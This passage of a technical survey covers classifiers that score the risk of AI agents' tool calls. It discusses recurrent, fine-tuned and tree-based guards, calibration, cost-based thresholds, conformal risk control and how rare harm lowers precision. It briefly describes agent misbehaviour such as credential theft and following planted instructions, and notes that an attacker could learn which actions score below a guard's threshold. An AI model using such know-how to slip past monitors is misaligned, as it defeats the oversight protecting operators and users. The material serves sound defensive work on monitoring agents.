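*DreamGuard* uses a GRU to detect harm that builds up over several steps. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each call looks routine, and only the earlier calls show that the link exposes a confidential file.

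The system converts text to embeddings with Qwen3-4B, a language model whose weights stay fixed, and trains the rest in two stages. In the first stage, the network receives the session so far and the proposed action, and learns to predict the embedding of what the agent will observe next, such as the tool's result. Recorded sessions already contain these observations, so this stage needs no labels. Training on them isn't leakage, because the network has to predict the next observation and never receives it as an input when it scores a new action.

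The second stage uses labels to train two outputs. One estimates whether the proposed action is an immediate hazard, and the other estimates whether the session is heading towards one. For the second output, the label is 1 at the first hazard step. For a step *d* places earlier, up to a chosen limit, it is

label = e^(−(*d* − 1)/ρ),

where ρ (rho) sets how quickly the label falls. In the earlier example of credential theft, the fourth step, the upload, was the hazard. With ρ = 2, the encoding step would get a label of 1, the script 0.61 and the list of configuration files 0.37. Preparatory steps therefore contribute to training even though they do no harm themselves.

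The team trained the model and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of sessions in which risk accumulates, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% |

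The SafetyDrift result looks excellent but seems to rest on very few sessions. Its percentages fit 26 of 27 unsafe sessions and 1 of 27 safe ones, so one more mistake would change either rate by almost four points. On AgentDojo, *DreamGuard* did worse than AgentDoG-1.5, a fine-tuned guard model with an F1 of 80.0%. But *DreamGuard* was much faster, averaging 25 milliseconds per call against about a second for AgentDoG-1.5.

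The system also intervened before the first hazard step in 96.3% of unsafe sessions on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. The second figure is lower partly because ASSE-Security mostly contains immediate hazards, which give little warning.

The team then removed parts of the system and repeated the test on ASSE-Security.

| Version | Unsafe sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | F1 |
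|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% |
| Without the first training stage | 100% | 92.0% | 70.3% |
| Without the second training stage | 64.1% | 2.4% | 77.1% |
| Without the recurrent model | 100% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| Without the immediate-hazard output | 37.5% | 7.1% | 52.1% |

Without the first stage, the system flagged nearly everything, which suggests that learning to predict ordinary results helps it recognise harmless sessions. But all these figures depend on the thresholds. A version that flags 92% of safe sessions might still rank sessions fairly well and need only a higher threshold on this benchmark. AUROC would help distinguish poor ranking from a threshold that is too low, but the comparison doesn't include it.

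Zavrak found no benefit from a different kind of pretraining without labels, in which a network learned to match two altered copies of the same benign session. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained network reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for one trained from scratch. Predicting the next result may be a better pretraining task, but nobody appears to have compared the two on the same sessions.

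### Language models fine-tuned to label risk

The encoders in the previous examples produce the same embedding for a given text whatever the task. Fine-tuning trains the language model further on labelled actions, so it can learn which small differences in wording make an action harmful. The BraveGuard models, for example, were fine-tuned on whole-session labels.

A fine-tuned model can return a score without writing any text. ProCreations' *auto-1b* has about a billion weights and estimates the probability that a proposed action should be denied, given the user's request and the earlier calls. Its 712,000 training examples include pairs of nearly identical calls with opposite labels, where only the request or the history differs. On 3,000 test examples, it approved 4.1% of dangerous calls and denied 3.2% of safe ones, for an accuracy of 96.4%. GPT-5.6-Luna, a general model that was prompted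 but not fine-tuned, reached 97.0% but took about 3 seconds per call, compared with 10 milliseconds for *auto-1b*.

These figures come from the developer, ProCreations, which has not measured the model's performance on real traffic. Language models produced both the examples and the training labels. The model did worst on destructive file operations, where mistakes are hardest to undo. It approved 11.4% of them, compared with 0.8% of calls that followed planted instructions.

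Other guard models write their verdict as text. *SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained two of these to judge agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, code and tool descriptions. Before any tool runs, the guard receives a user's request and a skill and predicts whether the combination is risky, so it judges a whole task rather than a single proposed action. The labels came from records of what happened when agents ran such tasks.

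The dataset contained 1,200 examples, with 960 for training and 240 for testing. Half of the 1,200 were risky. After training, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 0.770 and Qwen3-4B reached 0.725. The comparison methods, which included existing guards and the same two models before training, scored between 0.450 and 0.510. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Training clearly helped, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because none of the comparison methods was trained on these labels. A simple text classifier trained on the same 960 examples would have been a more informative comparison. The 1,200 examples came from only 200 skills, and Tian and colleagues don't say whether the same skills appeared in both the training and test sets, so the guard may have partly learned which skills tend to be risky. With only 240 test examples, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.770 result runs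 from about 0.71 to 0.82.

*SkillAtlas* trained both of its models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each example, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The more common method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce a given answer.

*Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?* (Fu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on synthetic logs from tool servers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.61 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.83 after GRPO. Recall was 0.81 after both stages, so the second gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 137 to 31 on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning had taught the model superficial cues, since every risky log had a benign lookalike. The evidence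 for GRPO is mixed, because Qwen3-4B improved only from 0.55 to 0.65 with it, and both models received GRPO after supervised fine-tuning, not in place of it.

### Predicting harm early in a session

Fine-tuned models can also predict what will happen later in a session. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard called Vanguard, which first summarises what is likely to happen next and then judges whether the session is safe. The training data consisted of 75,180 examples from simulated sessions, which GPT-5.5 had labelled safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. During training, a summary received a higher reward if it resembled what later happened and if it led to a correct verdict.

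The team tested how early the guard could detect danger by restricting it to the first part of each session. They measured attack success, the share of test cases in which the harm still occurred, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Part of the session available | Average attack success with Vanguard |
|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.280 |
| First 50% | 0.175 |
| First 75% | 0.121 |
| All of it | 0.072 |

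Without a guard, the average was 0.43, so even the first quarter of a session contained useful evidence. The results varied by benchmark. On LPS-Bench, which tests for unsafe planning in long computer tasks, attack success was still 0.498 when Vanguard had only the first quarter. Another guard, Qwen3Guard, did better with the first quarter, at 0.332, but rose to 0.500 with the whole session. This is odd, because more information should help a guard. Qwen3Guard may have stopped many sessions early for poor reasons. Attack success alone can't reveal this, because a guard that blocks everything would score zero.

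In AgentDojo, agents completed 68.0% of the harmless tasks both without a guard and with Vanguard when it had the whole session. They completed 63.9% when Vanguard had only the first quarter of the session.

The written summaries seem to help the guard. When Xiong and colleagues trained it without them, the average attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 14.9%, and agents completed only 52.6% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Giving the guard a summary of what really happened next reduced attack success from 7.2% to 5.2%, so better forecasts could still help a little.

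### Trees and networks on the same agent sessions

None of these results shows that a network is better than boosted trees, because the studies didn't train trees on the same data. Zavrak did compare them on the same data, using completed sessions. The trees and the MLP both used embeddings of each call's arguments and response. To give every session the same number of features, Zavrak took the average and maximum of each embedding dimension across the session's calls, which discards the order of the calls. The graph networks received the calls separately, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that shared data. Each layer in these networks updates a call's numbers using those of the calls linked to it.

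| Model | RAS-Eval | ATBench | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 0.758 | 0.986 |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 0.784 | 0.982 |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.971 |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 0.743 | 0.956 |
| MLP | 0.896 | not tested | not tested |

The values are AUROCs. On RAS-Eval, where the test tasks were new, both kinds of tree clearly beat the networks. Zavrak puts the lead over the best graph network at 6 to 8 percentage points, although the reported values give just under 6. The differences on the other data were small, and XGBoost was slightly behind GraphSAGE on ATBench. The trees also led the MLP by 8 points with identical inputs, so their advantage on RAS-Eval did not come from better features.

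Trees may have done well because the benchmark had only 4,402 sessions for training a network. Another graph network reached an AUROC of 0.800 with about 350 labelled sessions and 0.944 with ten times as many. The same network scored 0.891 in the main comparison, which divided the tasks differently. A six-point difference on one benchmark is therefore moderate evidence for trees. It provides little evidence about long sessions in which order matters, because ATBench sessions typically have only two or three calls.

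### Tabular foundation models

Features of agent actions form a table with one row per action, and trees have long been the standard choice for tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues asked in the title of a 2022 paper, cited in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026), why trees "still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data". Neural networks known as tabular foundation models now compete with trees. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first of them to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks was TabPFN v2, an earlier version of the same model.

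TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. As *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains, its developers train it in advance on a large collection of synthetic tables generated from random models of cause and effect. An operator then gives it the labelled log and a new action together, and it returns a prediction without changing its weights, so it needs no separate training run on the log.

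The latest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), accepts up to a million rows. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, its strongest variant beat the best method that wasn't a foundation model in 96% of comparisons. But TabArena uses random splits, whereas agent logs are grouped by session, ordered in time and sometimes very large. Prior Labs found that tuned combinations of MLPs still did best on datasets with any of these properties. On grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives.

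Prior Labs was testing its own product, and other results are less favourable to this family of models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759), but lower on a diabetes dataset and a heart disease dataset. All of this evidence comes from general tables, so an operator would have to test the models on agent actions.

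Trees are also convenient. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that CatBoost, another implementation of boosted trees, performs very well without tuning. It may be possible to combine the two approaches. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) proposes transferring what a tabular foundation model has learned into boosted trees that run on an ordinary processor.

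### Choosing a model

The number of harmful examples is a better guide to choosing a model than the size of the log. With a few dozen, an operator should probably use logistic regression or shallow trees with a handful of features. The 1,000 harmful actions in the invented log would be enough for boosted trees. A network trained from scratch on text or long sequences would probably need more, although fine-tuning can start from a model that already handles language.

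A classifier needs text as an input if features such as the origin of an account number can't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. An easy first step is to give boosted trees embeddings of the text alongside the other features. If the trees still miss harm that depends on exact wording or on what the user had authorised, a fine-tuned language model is worth testing. A recurrent model makes more sense if harm develops over many calls and counts of earlier calls don't capture it.

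Agent-Sentry's trees, *auto-1b* and *DreamGuard* all take about 25 milliseconds or less, so speed alone doesn't rule out the last two. They depend on much larger models, though, and may need a graphics processor to be this fast. Guards that write text are usually slower, and Vanguard has to write both a summary and a verdict at every step.

Companies that must reproduce a decision later have a reason to prefer trees, which return the same score whenever the same saved model receives the same features. Networks can do this too, but it takes more care. *DreamGuard* draws part of its internal state at random, so the operator would have to reuse the same random numbers to reproduce a score. Compressing a network to save memory can also change its decisions. When ProCreations converted its model to 8-bit numbers, about 1 verdict in 20 changed.

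Logistic regression is the easiest model to explain to a reviewer because each feature has one weight. Feature attributions similarly help explain trees, but they help much less with embeddings, which the approvers at Royal Bank of Canada couldn't interpret. Vanguard writes a brief reason for each verdict, which is easier to understand, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the verdict.

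Boosted trees are therefore a sensible first choice for most operators with a labelled log, with logistic regression as a simple comparison. A neural network is worth using instead if it catches more harmful actions than the trees at the same false-positive rate, on sessions from the operator's own log that neither model has trained on.

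## From scores to probabilities and decisions

A classifier can rank actions well and still give scores that are far from the true rates of harm. This doesn't matter if an operator only wants to review the 100 riskiest actions of the day. But to compare an action's expected damage with the cost of reviewing it, the operator needs a calibrated probability, which is a score that matches the actual rate of harm.

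### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

A common reason is class weighting, the extra weight that many operators give to harmful actions in training. The weight is often the ratio of harmless to harmful examples, which is 99 in the invented log. Training then treats each harmful action as if it had occurred 99 times, so the predicted odds of harm, *p* / (1 − *p*), are 99 times too high.

| Group in the invented log | True share harmful | True odds | Odds × 99 | Score after weighting |
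|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.429 | 42.4 | 0.98 |
| B | 2.5% | 0.0256 | 2.54 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.22% | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The order of the groups stays the same, and so does the AUROC of 0.88. To recover the true rates, the operator divides the odds by the weight. For a score *s* and a weight *w*, this gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)).

The correction is exact here because the weighted classifier has learned each group's odds perfectly. A real classifier only approximates them, so the operator should still check the corrected scores on held-out actions.

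Agent-Sentry and SENTRY both weight their classes in this way, so their cut-offs cannot be read as frequencies of harm. Sequeira and colleagues expect their trees to give well-calibrated probabilities if the training data are plentiful and resemble real use, but the weighting makes calibration worse. They chose cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.66 to divide the range into thirds.

Choosing which examples to include has the same effect as weighting. Arulpragasam and colleagues trained SENTRY on about four harmless changes for every harmful one and gave the harmful ones a weight of about 4. They call a change "high risk" if it scores at least 0.90. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 4 to remove the weighting gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% risk, but only for changes in their sample. If one in 1,000 changes in the bank's daily traffic caused a major incident, and the sampled changes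 were typical of their class, a score of 0.90 would mean a risk of about 0.9%.

Some scores depend on an assumed prevalence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard for chat text that estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. The paper converts the ratio of these two likelihoods into a probability by assuming that both classes are equally common. A score of 0.9 then means the text is nine times as likely if it is unsafe as if it is safe. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the odds that this one is unsafe are 9 × 1/99 ≈ 0.09, and the probability is 8.3%.

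### Measures of calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, an operator sorts held-out actions into bins by score and plots the share of each bin's actions that proved harmful against the bin's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The weighted scores in the invented log give points at (0.98, 0.30), (0.72, 0.025) and (0.18, 0.002), all far below the diagonal.

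Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = sum over bins of (actions in bin / all actions) × |average score − share harmful|.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. It does not require bins. Lower is better for both measures.

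| Scores given to the invented log | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of each group | 0.88 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Weighted scores | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 for every action | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0099 |

The last row has a perfect ECE even though every action gets the same score. The Brier score reflects this only slightly because harm is so rare.

A classifier can also have a low ECE despite a serious error. Suppose it gives groups B and C their true rates but scores group A at 0.90 instead of 0.30. The ECE is only 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, but the scores are three times the true rate in the group with most of the harm. An operator should therefore check the high-scoring bins separately. Researchers usually calculate a guard model's ECE from its confidence in its verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", so ordinary safe cases can dominate that figure too.

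### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

An operator can correct scores after training by fitting a function that converts them to probabilities. This requires labelled actions that the classifier was not trained on, with harmful ones in the same proportion as in real traffic. If the operator oversampled some actions, the operator has to reweight them to match their share of real traffic.

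Platt scaling, from a 1999 paper by John Platt, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, by minimising the log loss:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*az* + *b*))),

where *z* is the classifier's score in log-odds. For the weighted scores in the invented log, the best values are *a* = 1 and *b* = −ln 99 = −4.6, which is the same correction as dividing the odds by 99. Because it fits only two numbers, Platt scaling can work with a fairly small set of labels.

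Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017, fits a single number, *T*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

Setting *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which helps if a network is overconfident. But no score can cross 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct the effect of class weighting. Group B's weighted score of 0.72 would stay above 0.5 at any temperature, although its true rate is 0.025.

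Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled actions by score and finds values *f*₁ ≤ *f*₂ ≤ … ≤ *f*ₙ that minimise

sum of (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)².

The program starts with the labels and averages neighbours wherever a value is lower than the one before it. Five actions with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 get the values 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The method can correct distortions of any shape, but it needs more data than the other two. In this example, a single harmful action at the top gives all higher scores a probability of 1.

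When harm is rare, the main difficulty is getting enough labeled examples of it. A random sample of 1,000 actions from the invented log would contain about 10 harmful ones. Group A would supply about 20 of the actions, 6 of them harmful, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate of harm would run from 15% to 52%. Group C would supply about 900, two of them harmful. About one sample in seven would include no harmful action from group C, and isotonic regression would then put the group's risk at exactly zero. SENTRY's developers had about 183 harmful changes, so setting aside a fifth of them for calibration would have provided only about 37 and left fewer for training.

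Hossain and colleagues compared two of the methods on the learned risk score in NEXUS, their monitor for agents' plans. They fitted each method on 60 cases and tested it on 128 synthetic ones.

| Scores in NEXUS | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

They chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit on 60 cases. The two methods differ in ECE by 0.001, which is negligible because changing the label of a single test case could move the ECE by up to 0.008.

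Two of the reported figures also conflict. With a cut-off of 0.70, the corrected score alone caught only 37.9% of the 103 unsafe plans, so the other 64 scored below 0.70. Each of those adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the total squared error, which would put the Brier score at 0.045 or more, above the reported 0.041. The two results may come from different versions of the model. Because 80% of the test plans were unsafe, good calibration on them wouldn't carry over to traffic in which harm is rare.

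### How well guard models are calibrated

Most of the evidence concerns guard models for chat. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. When attackers disguised harmful prompts, WildGuard was accurate, with an F1 of 92.8%, but badly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%.

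Corrections helped less when they were fitted on data from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small set of prompts and applied it to all the other benchmarks. Llama-Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but it rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, the best calibrated model on responses. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures how strongly a guard leans towards "safe" or "unsafe" when the input is blank, and adjusts the guard's other verdicts to compensate. This improved most models on prompts but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

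Newer guards are better calibrated on chat. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.75% for their guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Agent records seem harder. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested public guards on agent records and on policies supplied by the user. Every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one type of input it had not been trained for.

To address this, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent records, and trained a small guard on all the versions. Training penalised the guard if its confidence in one version differed from the probability it gave the correct label in the others, with a larger penalty for overconfidence. Across three benchmarks, average ECE was 35 points lower than the starting model's. F1 also rose by 45 points, so much of the improvement in ECE probably came from fewer wrong verdicts.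 A guard that is nearly certain of every verdict has an ECE close to its error rate, so making fewer errors lowers its ECE even if it stays just as confident when it is wrong.

### Thresholds from costs

With calibrated probabilities, an operator can calculate thresholds from the costs of each decision, an approach that Charles Elkan set out in a 2001 paper. Suppose that in the invented log a review costs 5, blocking a harmless action costs 50 and executing a harmful one costs 500. If reviewers always decide correctly, the expected cost for an action with probability of harm *p* is

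- 500*p* to allow it,
- 5 to review it,
- 50(1 − *p*) to block it.

Allowing an action has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if 500*p* < 5, which means *p* is below 1%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing if 50(1 − *p*) < 5, which means *p* is above 90%. The operator should review everything in between. If nobody were available for reviews, the only threshold would be 9.1%, where 500*p* = 50(1 − *p*).

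The table applies these thresholds to the calibrated scores and, by mistake, to the weighted ones.

| Group in the invented log | Decision with calibrated score | Cost | Decision with weighted score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30: review | 10,000 | 0.98: block | 70,000 |
| B | 0.025: review | 40,000 | 0.72: review | 40,000 |
| C | 0.0022: allow | 100,000 | 0.18: review | 450,000 |
| Total | | 150,000 | | 560,000 |

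Allowing every action would cost 500,000, and so would reviewing every action. The operator would therefore be better off with no classifier than with the weighted scores, even though these rank the actions exactly as well as the calibrated ones. The operator could also leave the scores uncorrected and convert the thresholds to the weighted scale, where 1% becomes 0.50 and 90% becomes 0.9989.

Calibration errors cost money only if they move an action's score across a threshold. Group B's score could be anywhere between 1% and 90% without changing the decision. If it fell to 0.9%, the operator would allow the whole group and lose another 60,000.

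A threshold can do no better than guessing even when the ranking is perfect. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, on a kind of prompt that had not been used to set their thresholds. One probe had an AUROC of 1.000 but a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of each class it got right) of only 0.500. Resetting the threshold with 24 examples raised this to 0.972 without changing the probe. So few examples were enough because the probe separated the two classes almost perfectly, which a classifier of real agent actions is unlikely to do.

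Hossain and colleagues also chose the two thresholds in NEXUS by assigning penalties to allowing unsafe plans and interfering with safe ones. They tried 25 combinations of penalties, and all of them led to the same thresholds. In their test, hand-written rules determined which plans the system flagged, and the learned score only affected what happened to those plans next. The result is therefore weak evidence about how sensitive thresholds are to the penalties when a classifier makes the decision alone.

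### When severity varies

Assuming the same damage of 500 for every harmful action is rarely realistic. If a harmful action would cause damage *c*, the expected damage from allowing it is *p* × *c*, and the threshold for review becomes 5 / *c*. The threshold is 50% for the misdirected memo, with damage of 10, and 0.05% for the production database, with damage of 10,000. *CASEL* (2026) calibrates the probability on held-out data, then uses the product of probability and consequence as one of its signals for each proposed tool call.

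Suppose harm from a reversible tool in the invented log costs 100 and harm from an irreversible one costs 5,000. The thresholds for review are then 5% and 0.1%. The actions in group B use reversible tools and have a harm rate of 2.5%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the operator can allow them. The 18,000 irreversible actions in group C have a harm rate of 0.22%, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so they now need review. This policy costs 136,000, compared with 266,000 for reviewing groups A and B as before, but it doubles the number of reviews from 10,000 to 20,000.

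### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

Reviewers also approve some harmful actions. If they catch a share *d* of them and never block a harmless one, a review has an expected cost of 5 + 500*p*(1 − *d*). Reviewing then has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 0.01 / *d* and 45 / (550 − 500*d*).

| Harmful actions that reviewers catch | Range for review | Cost on the invented log | Cost if the operator keeps 1% and 90% |
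|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% to 90% | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 1.1% to 45% | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% to 9.3% | 270,000 | 495,600 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers blocked dangerous commands. With reviewers like these, the operator should block group A outright and allow group B, which leaves nothing to review. Keeping the old thresholds would lead to almost as much loss as having no protection. Reviewers who receive only flagged actions may be more attentive than those testers, so an operator should measure *d* by occasionally adding known harmful actions to the review queue, without ever running them.

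Reviewers' time is also limited. If they can handle only 4,000 of the 10,000 actions in groups A and B, they should start where a review saves the most compared with the next-best choice. In group A, that choice is to block, at an expected cost of 35, so each review saves 30. In group B, it is to allow, at an expected cost of 12.5, so each review saves 7.5. The reviewers should therefore take all of group A and 2,000 actions from group B, for a total cost of 195,000. Reviewing the highest-scoring actions first isn't always right, because an action with a 95% risk has a lower expected cost if it is blocked than if it is reviewed.

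With a fixed number of reviews, good ranking can matter more than good calibration, and the two sometimes conflict. *STARS* (2026) scores the risk of agents' calls to skills. It compares settings mainly by ranking measures, such as the share of high-risk cases among the top 10% of scores, and uses ECE only to break ties. Some settings that found more high-risk cases with a fixed number of reviews had worse calibration, and decisions based on their thresholds were less reliable. An operator can avoid the conflict by choosing the setting that ranks best and then fitting Platt scaling with a positive *a*, which leaves the order unchanged.

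### What risk tiers leave out

Many systems convert scores to tiers such as low, medium and high. Tiers are easy to read, but they discard information that operators need to make decisions. With thresholds of 1% and 90%, a "medium" action could have an expected loss of anything from 5 to 450, so a reviewer with a long queue couldn't tell which of these actions to check first. If costs change later, the operator can't recalculate the decisions from tiers alone.

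The boundaries often don't reflect how much harm each kind of error does. SENTRY's "medium" tier starts at whichever cut-off between 0.30 and 0.75 brings precision and recall closest together. Precision and recall are equal when there are as many false alarms as missed incidents, and aiming for that balance makes sense only if both errors are about equally harmful. A bank that loses far more from an outage than from an extra review should choose a lower cut-off.

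Tiers that combine probability and severity can lose even more information. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) grades agents' tool use on a scale from 3 (no risk) to 0 (likely severe risk), and both "likely mild" and "possible severe" risk get a 1. If "likely" means 60% and "possible" means 10%, and the mild and severe damages are those of the memo (10) and the database (10,000), the expected losses are 6 and 1,000. Operators can still display tiers to users, but they should store the probability and the severity separately.

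### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can limit the rate of errors even if the scores aren't calibrated. A later extension, conformal risk control, does this for other kinds of loss. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A trained model scores each proposed action, and the user chooses a harm budget, α. The system then takes *n* labelled actions that the model has not trained on and finds the highest threshold τ for which

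(number of harmful actions with a score of τ or less + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Actions with scores up to τ run automatically. For actions with higher scores, a second model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or abort. The added 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. On average, the chance that a new proposed action is harmful and runs automatically is then at most α.

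If the operator of the invented log used all 100,000 labelled actions and set α to 0.5%, at most 499 harmful actions could fall below the threshold. Groups B and C contain 400, so they would run, and the system would hold group A. At 0.3%, only group C would run, and at 0.1%, nothing would. At 2%, everything would run, because only 1% of actions are harmful. The weighted scores would lead to the same decisions, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

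The guarantee limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues describe it differently, writing that with α = 1%, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But if the system executes only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful. The limit is also an average over all actions, so a single group can exceed it. With α at 0.5% in the invented log, 2.5% of the actions in group B would still do harm. A strict limit requires many labels. For α = 0.1%, the operator would need at least 999 labelled actions, even if none of those below the threshold were harmful.

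A guard that keeps within its budget doesn't necessarily reduce harm. On the harmful tasks in the CORA team's own benchmark, the harm rate was 4.4% with CORA and 3.6% for the phone agent AutoGLM without a guard. However, CORA was much better at choosing when to intervene, with an F1 of 85% compared with 40%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the labelled actions and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Random samples from stable traffic meet this condition. Actions in the same session usually don't, because each depends on the ones before it, so CORA keeps related stretches of a session together when dividing the data. CORA also proposes giving more weight to labelled actions from apps that have become more common since calibration. This can correct for a change in how often people use each app, but not for a new kind of attack within a familiar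 one. If an attacker learns which actions score below the threshold and deliberately chooses them, the average over past actions no longer limits the harm.

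## Testing a classifier when harmful actions are rare

Test sets for agent actions usually contain a far larger share of harmful actions than an agent's daily work does, because a random sample of 1,000 actions might include one harmful action or none. But precision depends on that share, so a classifier whose flags are mostly correct in a test may produce almost all false alarms in use.

### How precision depends on prevalence

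Let π (pi) be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Of *N* actions, π*N* are harmful, and the classifier flags π*RN* of these. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)*FN* of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

When the operator of the invented log flags groups A and B, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 9.3%. At the log's prevalence of 1%, the formula gives a precision of 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.092) = 8%, the same as counting the actions. If only 0.1% of actions were harmful and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to 0.9%. The AUROC would still be 0.88, because it doesn't depend on how common each class is.

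The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × *R* / *F*.

In the invented log, *R* / *F* is 8.6, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 8.6 at any prevalence. For half the flags to be correct, this ratio would have to be 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. With 80% recall, the false-positive rate would then have to be about 0.8% and 0.08%, respectively. Precision depends more on false alarms than on misses here. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision in the invented log from 8% to only 9.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 14.8%.

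Ignoring prevalence in this way is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson described it in 2000 for systems that detect computer intrusions, and Abbasi and colleagues apply his argument to agents.

### SENTRY at a lower prevalence

On Royal Bank of Canada's test set, SENTRY caught 22 of 35 incident-causing changes and raised 18 false alarms among the other 168, a recall of 62.9% and a false-positive rate of 10.7%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 changes at different prevalences. The first row uses the test set's prevalence, and the other rows use assumed ones.

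| Prevalence | Harmful changes | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2% (test set) | 1,724 | 1,084 | 887 | 55% |
| 1% | 100 | 63 | 1,061 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 1,070 | 0.6% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the bank would get about 170 false alarms for every incident-causing change it caught. The true prevalence may be lower still. The bank's roughly 183 incident-causing changes occurred over five and a half years, or about 33 a year, and Arulpragasam and colleagues write that financial institutions process hundreds of thousands of changes annually. If the bank made 100,000 changes a year, the prevalence would be about 0.03% and the precision about 0.2%.

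On the other hand, the false-positive rate may be lower for ordinary changes than in the test, where some of the changes counted as harmless had caused minor incidents. These probably resemble changes that caused major incidents more than ordinary changes do, so the classifier may flag them more often. If the false-positive rate on ordinary changes were 3%, precision at 0.1% prevalence would be 2.1%. The published confusion matrix combines ordinary changes with those that caused minor incidents, so the size of this effect is unclear.

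A precision of 0.6% would be too low for blocking changes automatically, but the score could still help the bank's approvers, who already review every change. The flags would point them to about 11% of changes, including 63% of those that cause major incidents.

### Rare attacks on agents

Tests of monitors for AI agents have the same problem. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied this share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. The audit may have missed relevant work because the team used targeted searches instead of a systematic review.

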